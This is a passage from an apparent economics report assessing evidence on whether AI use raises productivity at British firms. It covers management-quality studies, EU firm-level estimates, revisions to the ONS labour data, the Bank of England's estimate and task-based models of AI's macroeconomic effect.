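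For a typical firm, the sums are small enough that the question hardly arises. Suppose a firm of ten people spends £2,000 a year on AI, the median among those that spent anything in 2024, and an hour of work costs it £20. The software pays for itself if it saves 100 hours a year, or about a quarter of an hour a week for each person, and if they put that time to good use. (This ignores the hours they spend learning to use it, which could easily cost more than the software in the first year.)

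Even for this firm, its answers to the government's survey could not show whether the money was well spent. The return on a year's spending is:

(value of the gain − cost) ÷ cost

If AI saves the ten people 300 hours in total and they spend that time on work that customers pay for, the gain at £20 an hour is £6,000, a return of 200%. If they spend the 300 hours in longer meetings, the gain is zero and the firm has lost its £2,000, a return of −100%. In both cases the technology manager could tell the interviewer that productivity is up and operating costs have hardly changed. A question about revenue might distinguish the two cases, but an extra £6,000 is easy to miss in a firm with sales of £1 million.

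## Management and workflow change in firms that use AI

TPI attributes weak returns from AI mainly to how firms are run. If this is right, well-run firms should get more from the same tools than badly run ones, and firms that improve their management should see their returns rise. The best British data on management show which kinds of firms start using AI rather than how much they gain from it.

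### Which British firms use AI

*More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the Management and Expectations Survey, which the ONS runs every three years. The survey covers firms with at least ten staff, excluding those in farming, finance and the public sector. The study links firms' answers about management in 2020 to the same firms' answers about technology in 2023, so AI that a firm took up after 2020 can't explain its management score.

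The score runs from 0 to 1 and averages the answers to 16 questions on four subjects. The questions on continuous improvement ask whether a firm only reacts to problems or also changes its processes to prevent them. Those on key performance indicators (KPIs), the figures a firm tracks, ask how many there are and how often managers and staff review them. Those on targets ask how the firm sets them, who knows about them and whether it rewards people for meeting them. The questions on employment practices cover promotion, training and how the firm deals with poor performance.

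The score measures *organisational capital*, meaning the management practices, routines and know-how that a firm needs to use a technology well. It favours formal methods, so a well-run family business with few written targets would probably score low.

Of the 7,525 firms that answered the technology questions, 8.6% used AI in their work, and half said AI did not apply to their business. The main analysis leaves out that half, along with firms that were only testing AI or didn't know whether they used it. It compares users with firms that considered AI applicable but had never tried it. This leaves 1,292 firms, nearly a third of them users. In simplified form, the equation is:

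probability of using AI = β × management score + adjustments for productivity, size, industry, age and region

The estimate of β was between 0.24 and 0.27, depending on the adjustments, and Coyle and colleagues revised it slightly in September 2026, to between 0.25 and 0.28. If two otherwise similar firms have management scores of 0.5 and 0.7, the better-managed one is about five percentage points more likely to use AI. The link is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. AI users scored 0.61 on average and non-users 0.59, and the whole equation accounts for only about 2% of the variation in which firms use AI.

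Coyle and colleagues argue that AI depends on management in a way that most other technologies don't. The table gives their estimates of β for five technologies, first among firms that considered the technology applicable and then with the "not applicable" firms included.

| Technology | Share of applicable firms using it | β, applicable firms only | β, all non-users included |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 32% | 0.26 | 0.21 |
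| Cloud computing | 93% | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Robotics | 40% | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Specialised software | 93% | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Specialised equipment | 89% | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Among firms that considered a technology applicable, management quality predicts AI use best, followed by cloud computing use, and hardly predicts use of the other three technologies. But about nine in ten of these firms already use cloud computing, specialised software and specialised equipment, which leaves few non-users to compare them with. Coyle and colleagues make this point about cloud computing. When the other firms are included, better-managed firms are more likely to use each of the five technologies, and the link is stronger for cloud computing and software than for AI.

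Whether it is fairer to leave out firms that answer "not applicable" depends on what they mean by it. A law firm has no use for robots however good its managers are, so it makes sense to leave it out. But a haulier that says AI doesn't apply to its business may not have checked whether it could use AI, which is part of a manager's job. Robotics gives the most reliable contrast with AI, because many firms that could use robots don't, and management hardly predicts which ones do.

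Only KPIs and targets clearly predict AI use by themselves, with estimates of 0.22 and 0.17. The estimates for continuous improvement (0.10) and employment practices (0.08) could be due to chance. Coyle and colleagues suggest that targets make it clear who has to do what by when, and that shared figures help departments agree on where to use AI. Alternatively, they suggest, firms that already monitor their staff closely may want AI for more monitoring. The result for targets, where the questions include incentives, gives TPI more support than the result for employment practices, which include training.

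Among firms with several sites, those that decide on new products only at headquarters were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI than those that let individual sites decide. Coyle and colleagues think people close to the work are better at seeing where AI would help. They found no clear link between AI use and where firms decide on hiring or investment, although the estimate for hiring, at 5.2 points, was almost as large as the one for new products but less certain. They warn against treating any of these results as cause and effect. A franchise, for instance, may let each branch choose its own products and software for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

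*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found a similar but weaker pattern among listed American companies. Those with more accumulated overhead spending per employee, a common stand-in for organisational capital, were more likely to start using OpenAI's product for businesses. Without technology companies and those that spend heavily on research, the estimated association halves and could be due to chance.

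These studies explain which firms use AI but not which firms benefit from it. Coyle and colleagues say this clearly and leave the link between management and later gains to future research. Two of them, Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), found in *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?* that AI users and non-users had almost identical productivity in 2023. The management score also did not distinguish AI users from firms that were still testing AI, which matters because TPI's complaint is partly about firms that never get beyond pilots. However, the comparison between users and testers covers only 849 firms and is very imprecise, so good managers may still be better at getting past a pilot.

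### The 4% estimate

The most useful estimate of AI's effect on a whole firm is that using it raises labour productivity by 4% on average in the European Union. The estimate comes from *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper that combined company accounts with the European Investment Bank's yearly survey of about 12,000 firms in the EU and 800 in the US.

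Productive firms can more easily afford AI, so the researchers used American firms as a guide instead of simply comparing users with non-users. For a Polish food company with 120 staff, for example, they looked for American firms of the same size in the same sector, with similar investment, innovation, finances and management, and calculated the share that used AI. That share became the Polish company's *exposure* to AI, whether or not it used AI itself. Unlike the company's own decision, this share can't depend on the talent of its managers or on a Polish subsidy.

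An invented example shows how this produces an estimate. Suppose that EU firms with high exposure are 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than those with low exposure, and 0.8% more productive. If AI is the only reason for the difference in productivity, then:

effect of using AI = 0.8% ÷ 0.20 = 4%

Part of the 4% could be a benefit of good management rather than of AI. Aldasoro and colleagues adjusted for country, sector, year and finances, which removes some other explanations, but they matched European firms to American ones partly on management practices. If well-managed American firms use more AI, as well-managed British firms do, then a well-managed European firm is assigned a high exposure to AI, and it would probably be more productive even without AI.

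The survey also counts big data analytics as AI. A retailer that has analysed its customers' purchases since 2019 could therefore count as an AI user even if none of its staff had ever used ChatGPT. The 4% estimate partly reflects this older technology, which firms had been learning to use for years.

Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to *capital deepening*, which means that each worker has more equipment and software. Wages were higher at the firms that used AI, and employment did not fall. If a third of a firm's income goes to capital, as in the office example earlier, capital per worker would have to rise by 12% for capital deepening alone to produce a 4% gain. Total factor productivity would not change, because the firm would produce more only by buying more equipment and software. Whether AI had paid off would then depend on what they cost.

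This doesn't fit well with TPI's view that management matters more than technology. But the evidence for capital deepening looks weaker than the evidence for the 4%. In their abstract, the researchers infer capital deepening from the lack of job losses, but a firm that had organised its work better could also produce more with the same staff. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no significant link between AI use and capital spending at large American companies. Firms that buy AI as a service pay for it as a running cost, so they can use a lot of it without owning more equipment.

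The evidence on training supports TPI's argument better. According to Slashdot's summary of the research, *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, an extra percentage point of spending on workforce training increased AI's effect on productivity by 5.9%, and an extra point on software and data increased it by 2.4%. Taken literally, the first figure would raise the gain from 4% to only about 4.2%. If it means 5.9 percentage points, the gain would be almost 10%, which would make training more important than the AI itself. Training did more than software and data on either reading. But the study used the American firms to predict which firms would use AI, not which would train their staff, so the firms that spent more on training may also have been better in other ways.

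### Why executives could miss a gain of 4%

In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, only about 16% of the firms that used AI had seen any effect on sales per employee. If all the gains had gone to that 16%, their productivity would have had to rise by an average of 25% for the average gain among all AI users to reach 4%. Few firms can have gained that much, so either many executives missed a gain or the average gain at their firms was well below 4%.

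Both are probably true. Cebr's *AI adoption and mid-sized firm productivity* (2026), a consultancy report for the bank HSBC UK, assumes that the full 4% takes four years to arrive. AI would then add about 1% a year to sales per employee, which is easy to miss among a firm's ordinary fluctuations. Aldasoro and colleagues also found that the gains went mostly to medium-sized and large firms, so executives of many small firms may have had little to notice.

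The surveys also count different users. The four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues found AI in 69% of firms, while the European survey found it in 45% of large firms and 24% of small ones. Many of the additional users in the four-country survey probably do little more than draft text with a chatbot. In *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don't?*, a European Central Bank blog post, Chaloupka, Lalinský and Lopez-Garcia (2026) also say that intensive use is still rare, although the number of users is growing fast. A few subscriptions are therefore unlikely to produce a 4% gain.

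Cebr nevertheless applied the 4% to British firms with sales of £15 million to £300 million. It estimates that a firm that began using AI productively in 2025 will gain £4.5 million in revenue in the fourth year. That is little more than 4% of the £104 million the average such firm earns, so it is not new evidence that British firms gain. The European study did not include British firms, so the calculation also assumes that they gain as much as those in the EU.

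In the S&P 500 study, companies in the early stages of using AI were 1–3% less profitable than non-users, while those that had built it deeply into their business were about 6% more profitable. The study found no significant link between AI use and revenue per employee. The profit pattern resembles the J-curve, but companies may also do more with AI because their profits are already rising. Deep use is rare, though it grew from 1% of companies in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025.

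### Leaders and laggards

The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), a business lobby group, gives a similar explanation to TPI's in *The adoption decade*, published with the consultancy Oliver Wyman in August 2026. Among leaders in AI deployment, 49% met or exceeded the return they expected, compared with 15% of laggards. The CBI thinks firms now differ in execution rather than technology. Some firms are redesigning workflows, setting rules for the use of AI and measuring returns, while others are still experimenting.

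The gap is large, but like Gartner's figure on cost savings, it measures returns against expectations. Leaders may be better at forecasting, or more careful about what they promise their boards. Even among the leaders, about half did not report the return they expected.

The same gap could appear even if redesign had no effect on returns. Suppose 200 firms try AI, and it pays off at 64 of them purely because of the kind of work they do. Those firms are keener to build on it, so 49 of them then redesign their workflows. Of the other 136 firms, 51 redesign theirs anyway. There are now 100 firms with redesigned workflows, of which 49% have good returns, and 100 without, of which 15% do. A survey of these firms afterwards would find the same percentages as the CBI's.

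Some of the real gap probably arises in this way, because firms tend to expand projects that work and drop those that don't, but nobody knows how much. Good managers may also both redesign workflows and choose better projects, and leading firms may have started earlier. Still, redesign very likely makes some difference. The software company that doubled its developers' output could hardly have done it without changing how it reviewed code.

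Case studies can follow events in order, which a single survey can't do. MIT Sloan (2026) reports research on a healthcare organisation that now uses 141 AI solutions. Support for staff who experimented with AI together, rather than technical capability, separated success from failure. The research measured innovation, though, and the number of tools in use doesn't show whether they saved money.

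The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) looked at several organisations and found that excluding employees from decisions about AI went with low reported uptake and poor returns, while organisations that were open with their staff and involved them did better. This is plausible, since the people who do a job usually know which parts of it waste their time. But managers who listen to their staff about AI may have always listened to them, and their organisations may have been doing better before AI arrived.

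Oliver Wyman and Accenture both sell advice on business change. Accenture was on the taskforce behind the CBI report, as was the software company Sage. As with McKinsey, these firms' commercial interests are a reason to be more careful with their explanation of the gap than with the gap itself.

### What TPI and the CBI recommend

The two sets of recommendations for firms overlap a good deal, and the evidence is mostly indirect.

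| Subject | TPI | CBI | Evidence on returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Set a clear direction | Boards decide on ambitions and acceptable risk | Surveys and case studies, no trial |
| Incentives | Create incentives for change | Judge AI by business results, not by the number of tools | Target-setting predicts who uses AI, not who profits |
| Skills | Give staff the skills and confidence to experiment safely | Teach the skills for each role while introducing AI | Firms in the EU that spent more on training gained more |
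| Workflows | Redesign whole workflows | Take a few high-value uses from pilot to full scale | Leaders report better returns, perhaps for other reasons |

TPI mainly wants staff to experiment, while the CBI mainly wants firms to concentrate on a small number of uses. A firm could experiment first and then concentrate. Coyle and colleagues favour a similar mix, in which teams close to the work look for uses and managers track the results. They warn that without tracking, a firm may end up with scattered experiments that never grow. However, they based this advice on evidence about who uses AI and did not test whether it improves returns.

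The CBI also asks the government for a clear way for firms to find out which regulators and rules apply to them, more use of AI in high-volume public services, and a temporary group of officials and business representatives, which the CBI would convene, to put the plans into action. It also wants a consistent national measure of how deeply firms use AI and what they gain, which would be valuable because British surveys provide little information about how much firms earn from AI.

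Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses*, argue that policymakers should help firms improve how they are run instead of focusing on the technology. Coyle and colleagues think subsidies or tax breaks may work for robots, which head office can choose on financial grounds, but AI needs different support, including help with KPIs and targets. This advice may be good, but it assumes that firms that learn to set targets will behave like firms that always set them. A firm could easily copy the targets without acquiring whatever else makes those firms well run.

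TPI's research before the AI report suggests that such help is unlikely to work in isolation. O'Mahony and van Ark concluded that separate measures on skills, digital technology or finance bring limited returns when they don't fit the way firms organise work and the support available locally. They think Britain's main difficulty is combining its resources so that they reinforce each other, rather than a lack of technology or scientific excellence. On this view, a firm that sends staff on an AI course but leaves their jobs unchanged should expect little benefit. The research covered much more than AI, so its general findings about productivity may not hold for AI in particular.

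The claim is also hard to disprove, because a supporter can blame any failed measure on something else that was missing. A proper test would give the same AI tool to four similar groups of firms. One group would get only the tool, another would also train staff, a third would redesign workflows, and the last would do both. Suppose their output per hour rose by 1%, 2%, 3% and 8% respectively. Training by itself added one point and redesign two, so if they worked independently, the last group should have gained 4%. The remaining gain comes from the combination:

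8% − 2% − 3% + 1% = 4 percentage points

If this figure were close to zero, firms could adopt TPI's recommendations one at a time and still get the full benefit of each. The European result on training is the closest to a test of this, but the firms chose how much training to provide.

### Other reasons for weak returns

A firm can do everything TPI recommends and still lose money if the technology costs more than it saves. Costs have limited the use of AI at some organisations McKinsey surveyed, but the price of the software is unlikely to be the main problem for a typical British firm, which spends very little on AI. Cost matters more for the small group of firms that account for most of the spending, especially those that run coding agents all day.

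Poor data could also hold firms back. AI is unlikely to forecast demand well for a shop that keeps its sales records in three incompatible systems, and the European finding that spending on software and data increased the gains from AI supports this. Coyle and colleagues checked whether KPIs and targets predict AI use only because firms that have them also have better data. After they adjusted for how many kinds of data analysis a firm carried out, KPIs and targets still predicted AI use. Data therefore doesn't fully explain which firms use AI, though it may still matter a great deal for which firms profit from it. Poor data is also partly a management problem, since managers decide which systems a firm keeps.

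Language models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so people have to check their work. Coyle and colleagues think this inconsistency is one reason AI needs more management than ordinary software. If they are right, more reliable models would reduce the need for good management. The GitHub study gives some support to this idea, because Claude Code users' gains jumped after the release of a better model, too suddenly for workplace reorganisation to explain. That is hard to reconcile with TPI's view that management matters more than technology, at least for the coding itself. TPI's argument is stronger for releasing the finished software, where the gains were much smaller.

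The last rival explanation is that firms need more time. ChatGPT had been available for about a year when Poquiz and Nguyen found no difference in productivity between users and non-users, and few firms can reorganise that quickly. As with the J-curve, only later data can distinguish delay from failure. If firms mostly need time, those that started in 2025 should have made about as much progress by 2028 as the leaders had after three years. If the outcome depends on management, some firms that started at the same time as the leaders, with the same tools, will still be far behind them.

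## What UK productivity statistics show so far

UK output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and output per worker was 2.0% higher, according to the ONS's *Labour productivity, UK* (2026). Output per worker had not grown so fast since early 2018, outside the pandemic. Firms that build and sell AI are clearly adding to national output, but there is little evidence so far that AI has made the rest of the economy much more productive.

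The rise in output per hour came from producing 2.0% more in 0.5% fewer hours:

(1 + 0.020) ÷ (1 − 0.005) − 1 = 2.5%

Recent disagreement about UK productivity has mostly been over the number of workers and the hours they work, because the competing estimates largely use the same output figures.

### Counting workers and hours

For many years the ONS asked people in its Labour Force Survey how long they had worked. People on holiday are less likely to reply, and when the ONS fills in their hours from earlier answers, it can count holidays as work. This error probably grew as response rates fell. In the survey results, people appeared to be taking less leave than the legal minimum.

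If the ONS overstates the growth in hours, it understates the growth in output per hour. In *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*, Taylor (2026) reports that a new method raises the estimate of average growth in output per hour between 2009 and 2019 from 0.7% to 1.3% a year. The slowdown after the financial crisis was therefore milder than economists had thought, though still large. The Resolution Foundation notes in *Revision of labour* (2026) that the new method doesn't change output or incomes.

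The survey also miscounted workers. Since January 2024 the ONS has improved it with larger samples, payments to respondents and more face-to-face interviews. The survey now finds more of the people who had jobs all along, which looks like employment growth. Over the six quarters to early 2026 it showed 377,000 more employees, while tax records showed 133,000 fewer, according to Du (2026), in *The boom in the denominator*. (Du is TPI's managing director.)

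Many analysts therefore switched to the payroll records that employers send to the tax authority, which cover nearly every employee. The Productivity Lab's *Q2 2026* (2026) explains that these records omit hours worked and the self-employed, so even payroll-based estimates of output per hour rely on the survey. The ONS's new method starts from people's usual hours, adjusts for leave, sickness and overtime, and uses whichever source is best for each part. Its estimates became the official headline measure on 17 November 2026.

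The choice of method makes a large difference to growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

| Source for workers and hours | Output per worker | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Labour Force Survey | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Payroll records, with hours from the survey | +1.4% | +0.7% |
| New method | +1.6% | +1.7% |

The new estimates also use revised output figures, which may explain a little of the difference. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026), in *Q3 2026*, warn against mixing the series. Comparing the latest 2.5% with the old 0.7% for the 2010s would suggest that growth had more than tripled, when on the new method it has roughly doubled.

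### A recovery in most sectors

The Resolution Foundation published its analysis in August 2026, before the new method was available. Pittaway and Hunsaker (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Policy Outlook*, used payroll records and tax returns to count workers. They found that output per hour grew by an average of 1.1% a year over the two years to mid-2026, after falling by 0.7% a year over the previous two. Output growth rose only from 0.9% to 1.3% a year, while growth in hours worked fell from 1.6% to 0.2%. Slower growth in hours accounts for 77% of the improvement.

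*UK national productivity trends* (Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen, 2026) also reports a recovery. Output per worker rose by 2.8% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 on payroll data, compared with 0.3% on the survey. The two findings are not independent, because both teams replaced the survey's count of employees with the same payroll records.

Pittaway and Hunsaker looked for the cause of the productivity growth by ruling out explanations. Workers moving between sectors contributed almost nothing. Hospitality's share of employee jobs, at 6.6%, was the same as in the late 2010s, and 12 of 19 sectors contributed more to productivity growth than they had in the previous two years. Employers didn't seem to be shedding low-paid jobs either, since in the year to April 2025 the number of jobs grew by 3.4% in occupations paying below the median and by 1.4% in those paying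 above it. Investment was 19% of GDP in both 2023 and 2025. The remaining explanation seems to be total factor productivity growth.

The case against investment is weaker than the others. When hours stop growing, capital per hour rises faster even if firms invest no more than before. If capital receives a third of income, as in the office example, the 1.4 percentage point slowdown in hours growth adds about 0.5 points to productivity growth, a quarter of the improvement. Pittaway and Hunsaker acknowledge this effect but calculate from British data since 1972 that a slowdown of this size would normally add only 0.3 points.

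Du points out that sector data can't show whether firms have improved. If a badly run restaurant closes and a better one hires its staff, hospitality's share of jobs stays the same and its output per job rises, though neither restaurant has changed. In 2024, the closure rate for firms was 14% and the rate of new firms was 12.6%. The data on occupations also end in April 2025, the month the minimum wage and employers' national insurance (a payroll tax) went up. In the year to July 2026, payroll employment fell 2.8% in hotels and restaurants and 0.3% overall. Du concludes that measured productivity has improved but that nobody yet knows whether British firms have become more productive.

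Du also argues that a rise in productivity is not a gain in capability when it comes from flat hours and output is growing more slowly than in the late 2010s. This objection is now somewhat weaker, because output grew by 2.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about as fast as in the late 2010s.

Pittaway and Hunsaker think it is too early to credit AI with productivity growth, partly because so few firms use it extensively. Information and communication, the sector that includes Britain's AI companies, contributed the most, at 0.5 percentage points a year. But it already contributed 0.4 points in 2016–19, before AI was in wide commercial use.

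An extra 0.1 points is small beside the improvement since 2022–24, which was nearly two points. That isn't quite a fair comparison, though, because the 0.1 is measured against the late 2010s. On the foundation's figures, overall growth is only 0.4 points higher than it was then, so the sector could account for about a quarter of the increase. (With such small rounded numbers, the true share could easily be half or double that.)

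### The Bank of England's estimate

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published on 5 November, puts a number on AI's contribution. It comes from the Decision Maker Panel, a monthly survey in which senior executives, mainly finance directors, answer questions about their own firm's sales, prices, wages and staff. The panel also supplied the British answers to the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues. Firms on the panel estimate that AI has raised their productivity by around 0.5% over the past three years. Spread evenly, that is:

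0.5% ÷ 3 = 0.17 percentage points a year

The Bank puts AI's contribution to growth in output per worker at about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024. Output per worker was growing at about 1.5% a year, so AI would account for roughly a tenth of that growth.

The 0.5% gain may not have been spread evenly over time or across firms. Far more firms use AI now than three years ago, and the tools are much better. If most of the gain came in the past year, AI could now be adding 0.3 or 0.4 points a year, and the Bank's average would understate its current effect. As in the other executive surveys, small gains are hard to notice. According to Pittaway and Hunsaker, 17% of UK businesses say AI has increased their revenue per employee over the past three years. If those firms produced the whole average gain, they would have gained about 3% each.

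The Bank considers two other explanations for the recovery. The first is that firms kept more staff than they needed in 2022 and 2023 because recruitment was hard. A hotel with ten staff and enough work for nine could later serve 11% more guests without hiring. Its output per worker would rise by 11%, but only once. The second is that a higher minimum wage and higher employer taxes led firms to cut low-paid jobs, which raises the average output of the remaining jobs.

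The Bank thinks the first of these cyclical effects explains much of the recovery, mainly because so many sectors have improved. A business cycle affects most industries in a similar way, whereas a new technology should help some much more than others. The Resolution Foundation takes the same breadth as a sign that the recovery is genuine. In its historical comparison, slower hours growth explains only a sixth of the improvement, which counts against the Bank's view. But the staff shortages after the pandemic were unusual, so past patterns may be a poor guide.

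AI's contribution so far is small on either view, so the disagreement matters more for future productivity growth. If the Bank is right, growth should fall back towards 1% a year as firms run out of spare staff to cut. Some firms have already told the Bank's regional agents that they can't cut any further.

Firms on the panel expect AI to add much more to productivity growth over the next three years, about 0.9 percentage points a year, roughly half from slower employment growth and half from faster output growth. That adds up to about 2.7%, more than the 2.25% that American executives forecast in the four-country survey. The Bank treats this as a reason productivity could grow faster than in its main forecast, which has growth returning to 1%.

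### AI companies and the firms that use AI

AI's effect is clearer in UK GDP figures than in productivity figures. The information and communication sector produced almost half of the economy's growth in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance* (2026). Output of computer programming and consultancy rose by 3.7% in three months, after rising by 3.8% in the previous three. *UK economy grows 0.7 per cent in third quarter* (Young, 2026) reports that the ONS named AI and cloud companies among the drivers of growth again in the third quarter.

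The Bank of England tried to separate AI from the technology sector's usual growth. It added up the output of computer programming, information services and publishing (which includes software) and subtracted their long-run trend. By this measure, new AI work has produced a little less than a fifth of the growth in GDP so far in 2026. Most of this seems to come from developing and installing AI, rather than from other firms becoming more productive with it.

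*EY lifts UK growth forecast to 1.6 per cent on AI investment* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the consultancy EY raised its forecast for GDP growth in 2026 from 0.9%, citing AI investment. This is not evidence about productivity, because investment can raise GDP long before it makes anybody more productive. For example, a consultancy that earns £1 million installing a chatbot at an insurer adds that amount to GDP, minus whatever it buys in, even if the insurer's staff never use the chatbot. It adds to national productivity only if its own staff produce more per hour than the average worker, or more than they did before.

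The output figures for individual sectors are also provisional. Pittaway and Hunsaker explain that since early 2024 the ONS has estimated them from firms' sales because it does not yet know what firms spent on supplies. This could be a particular problem for AI. If a British software company's sales rise by £10 million but it pays £6 million more to American suppliers for models and computing power, it has added only £4 million to the British economy, and early figures based on sales could miss the difference.

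AI's share of investment is even harder to identify. In *AI and growth*, Allas (2026) divided non-housing investment into 620 combinations of industry and asset type and judged how likely each was to involve AI. Investment in the "probably" AI-related group grew by 13.7% a year between 2022 and 2025 and accounted for about 13% of the total increase. The "possibly" group, which includes most software, accounted for another two thirds. On her classification, AI could account for as much as four fifths of the increase, or for an eighth or less. Allas thinks it is too early to say that AI is a major cause.

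### Economists who expect more from AI

Bruna Skarica, chief UK economist at Morgan Stanley, is more optimistic. She estimates that private-sector productivity growth has risen to 1.8% a year, close to its pace before the financial crisis (Milliken, 2026, *UK productivity showing sustained improvement, economists say*). She sees a similar pattern in the US, where the improvement began about a year earlier. Both economies rely heavily on services that might benefit from AI, so she expects the British improvement to last, as it did when offices adopted computers in the 1990s.

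The comparison with the US supports her forecast more than it supports the claim that AI started the rise in productivity growth. US productivity growth has been strong since about 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and few firms had changed much because of it. The timing fits that claim a little better in Britain, where the recovery began in 2024 and AI use has risen steadily since late 2023. But coding agents, which produced the largest gains in the GitHub study, only arrived in 2025.

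Robert Wood, chief UK economist at the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics, doubts that the gains will last. He points out that few British businesses say AI has reduced how many staff they need, except in a few jobs such as junior software developer. This is a good objection because the recovery came mostly from flat hours. If AI were the main cause, firms should be reporting that they need fewer people. Firms on the Decision Maker Panel also report almost no effect on employment. However, the Bank's agents hear that AI makes firms less likely to hire or to replace staff who leave, and managers may not count a job they never advertised as one that AI removed.

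Sector patterns don't suggest a large role for AI either. The Bank of England found that productivity growth has picked up in shops, hotels and restaurants, which are less exposed to AI. It has also picked up in information and communication, but is no higher than before the pandemic. Finance used to reduce national productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points a year and now has no effect. Banks can use AI for much of their work, but AI isn't needed to explain this improvement, because the industry had been shrinking and then stopped. Its output fell by 8.3% over 2023 and 2024, then grew by 0.2% in 2025.

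### How large an effect would show up

National productivity figures are too erratic to show an effect as small as the Bank's estimate. The ONS (2026) reports annual growth in output per hour of 4.1% in the third quarter of 2025, followed by 1.6%, 1.5%, 1.7% and 2.5%. These rates imply that output per hour jumped by about 2.5% between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, yet output per worker hardly moved. Taken literally, the figures mean that the average worker worked most of an hour less each week and produced about as much.

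Because of that jump, the measured growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. From the third quarter of 2024 to the same quarter of 2026, output per hour grew by 3.3% a year. Starting one quarter later reduces this to 2.3%. Output per worker, which avoids the problem with hours, grew by about 1.8% a year over the full two years. The ONS advises looking at longer trends.

A rough calculation shows how long the trend would have to be. Suppose that growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of *s* percentage points for reasons unrelated to AI, and that somebody compares the average of *n* years before AI with the average of *n* years after it. The smallest change that would stand out from chance is about:

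2 × s × √(2 ÷ n)

If s, the standard deviation of annual productivity growth, is one percentage point, a comparison of two-year periods can detect only changes of about 2 points or more. A comparison of ten-year periods can detect a change of 0.9 points. Detecting a change of 0.2 points, the top of the Bank's range, would take two periods of 200 years each. The British recovery, an improvement of nearly 2 points between two-year periods, would be on the borderline of detection.

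Data errors and changes in method add to the difficulty. According to Du, a problem with the Labour Force Survey that lasted about five weeks in May and June 2026 changed the payroll-based estimate of annual growth from 0.6% to 0.7%. That 0.1-point change is as large as the low end of the Bank's estimate for AI. The switch to the new method changed average growth in the 2010s by 0.6 points a year, at least three times the Bank's estimate.

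The national figures are therefore compatible with the Bank's estimate, but also with no effect from AI or one several times as large. New industry figures, due in March 2027, will allow better comparisons between sectors that are more and less exposed to AI, though they won't show which firms within a sector use it. For that, researchers would need to link firms' answers about AI to their output over several years and track which firms grew, shrank or closed. Poquiz and Nguyen's comparison of AI users and non-users stops in 2023, before the recovery began.

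## The estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 points a year

National statistics are too erratic to confirm or rule out an AI effect of half a percentage point a year, so the Productivity Institute's estimate has to rest on modelling. It is unclear how the institute arrived at 0.5 to 0.7 points. It states the result in a single sentence and doesn't give a time horizon, baseline or measure of productivity, or say what would count as closing the gap, all of which affect the size of the claim.

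An extra 0.5 to 0.7 points a year would leave productivity 2.5% to 3.5% higher after five years than it would otherwise have been, 5.1% to 7.2% higher after ten, and 10.5% to 15% higher after twenty. The ten-year gain would be worth about £150 billion to £215 billion a year in an economy of Britain's present size. Most estimates of this kind cover ten years, so TPI's probably does too.

TPI's estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 points a year could be relative to a UK without AI, or to one in which firms keep using it as they do now. The Bank of England estimates that AI has so far added 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. If TPI's range includes that effect, closing the gap would add only 0.3 to 0.6 points to what firms are already getting. If the range excludes it, AI would add 0.6 to 0.9 points in total.

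Taken literally, closing the gap means that every British firm gets all the benefit AI could give it. TPI may mean something more modest, such as average firms catching up with the best ones.

### From tasks to the whole economy

Estimates of AI's effect on a whole country usually start from a formula that the economist Daron Acemoglu set out in *The Simple Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

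rise in total factor productivity = share of GDP that comes from tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Economists usually split the share of tasks into two parts. *Exposure* is the share of tasks that AI could speed up, and adoption is the share of those tasks for which firms really use it. Suppose that 50% of tasks are exposed, that firms use AI for 40% of those, and that it saves 25% of the cost each time. (These are round numbers for illustration, not TPI's.) The gain after ten years is:

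0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5%

Spread over the decade, this comes to about 0.5 points a year, the bottom of TPI's range.

The formula relies on *Hulten's theorem*, named after the economist Charles Hulten. If translation makes up 1% of a country's GDP and becomes 20% cheaper, total factor productivity rises by 1% × 20% = 0.2% under the theorem. Cheaper translation also has knock-on effects, such as translators moving to other work, but economists can ignore them if the change is small and markets work well. In such markets, people and money are already where they are worth most, so moving a few of them makes almost no difference.

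The team of ten developers from earlier shows how output can fall short of the formula's figure when people are not in the roles where they add the most value. Before AI, each feature took half a week of somebody's time to write and half a week to check. With AI it takes 0.17 weeks to write and 0.38 weeks to check, a total of 0.55. Adding up the savings task by task, as the formula does, suggests that ten people should release 10 ÷ 0.55 = 18 features a week. But the team released only 13 while everybody kept their old role, and reached 18 only when two writers became checkers.

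A task-based estimate therefore assumes much of the reorganisation that TPI wants. This makes it a reasonable guide to what closing the gap would be worth, but it doesn't reliably predict what will happen if firms just buy the software.

### How much the inputs matter

Published values for the inputs vary widely. In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, a staff paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which AI could support 23% to 80% of tasks and raise productivity on them by 15% to 55%. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), four economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), expect between 30% and about 60% of British firms to use AI intensively by 2034.

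The table puts these values into the illustration, first one at a time and then all together.

| | Exposed | Adopted | Saving | Gain after ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 50% | 40% | 25% | 5.0% | 0.49 |
| Low exposure | 23% | 40% | 25% | 2.3% | 0.23 |
| High exposure | 80% | 40% | 25% | 8.0% | 0.77 |
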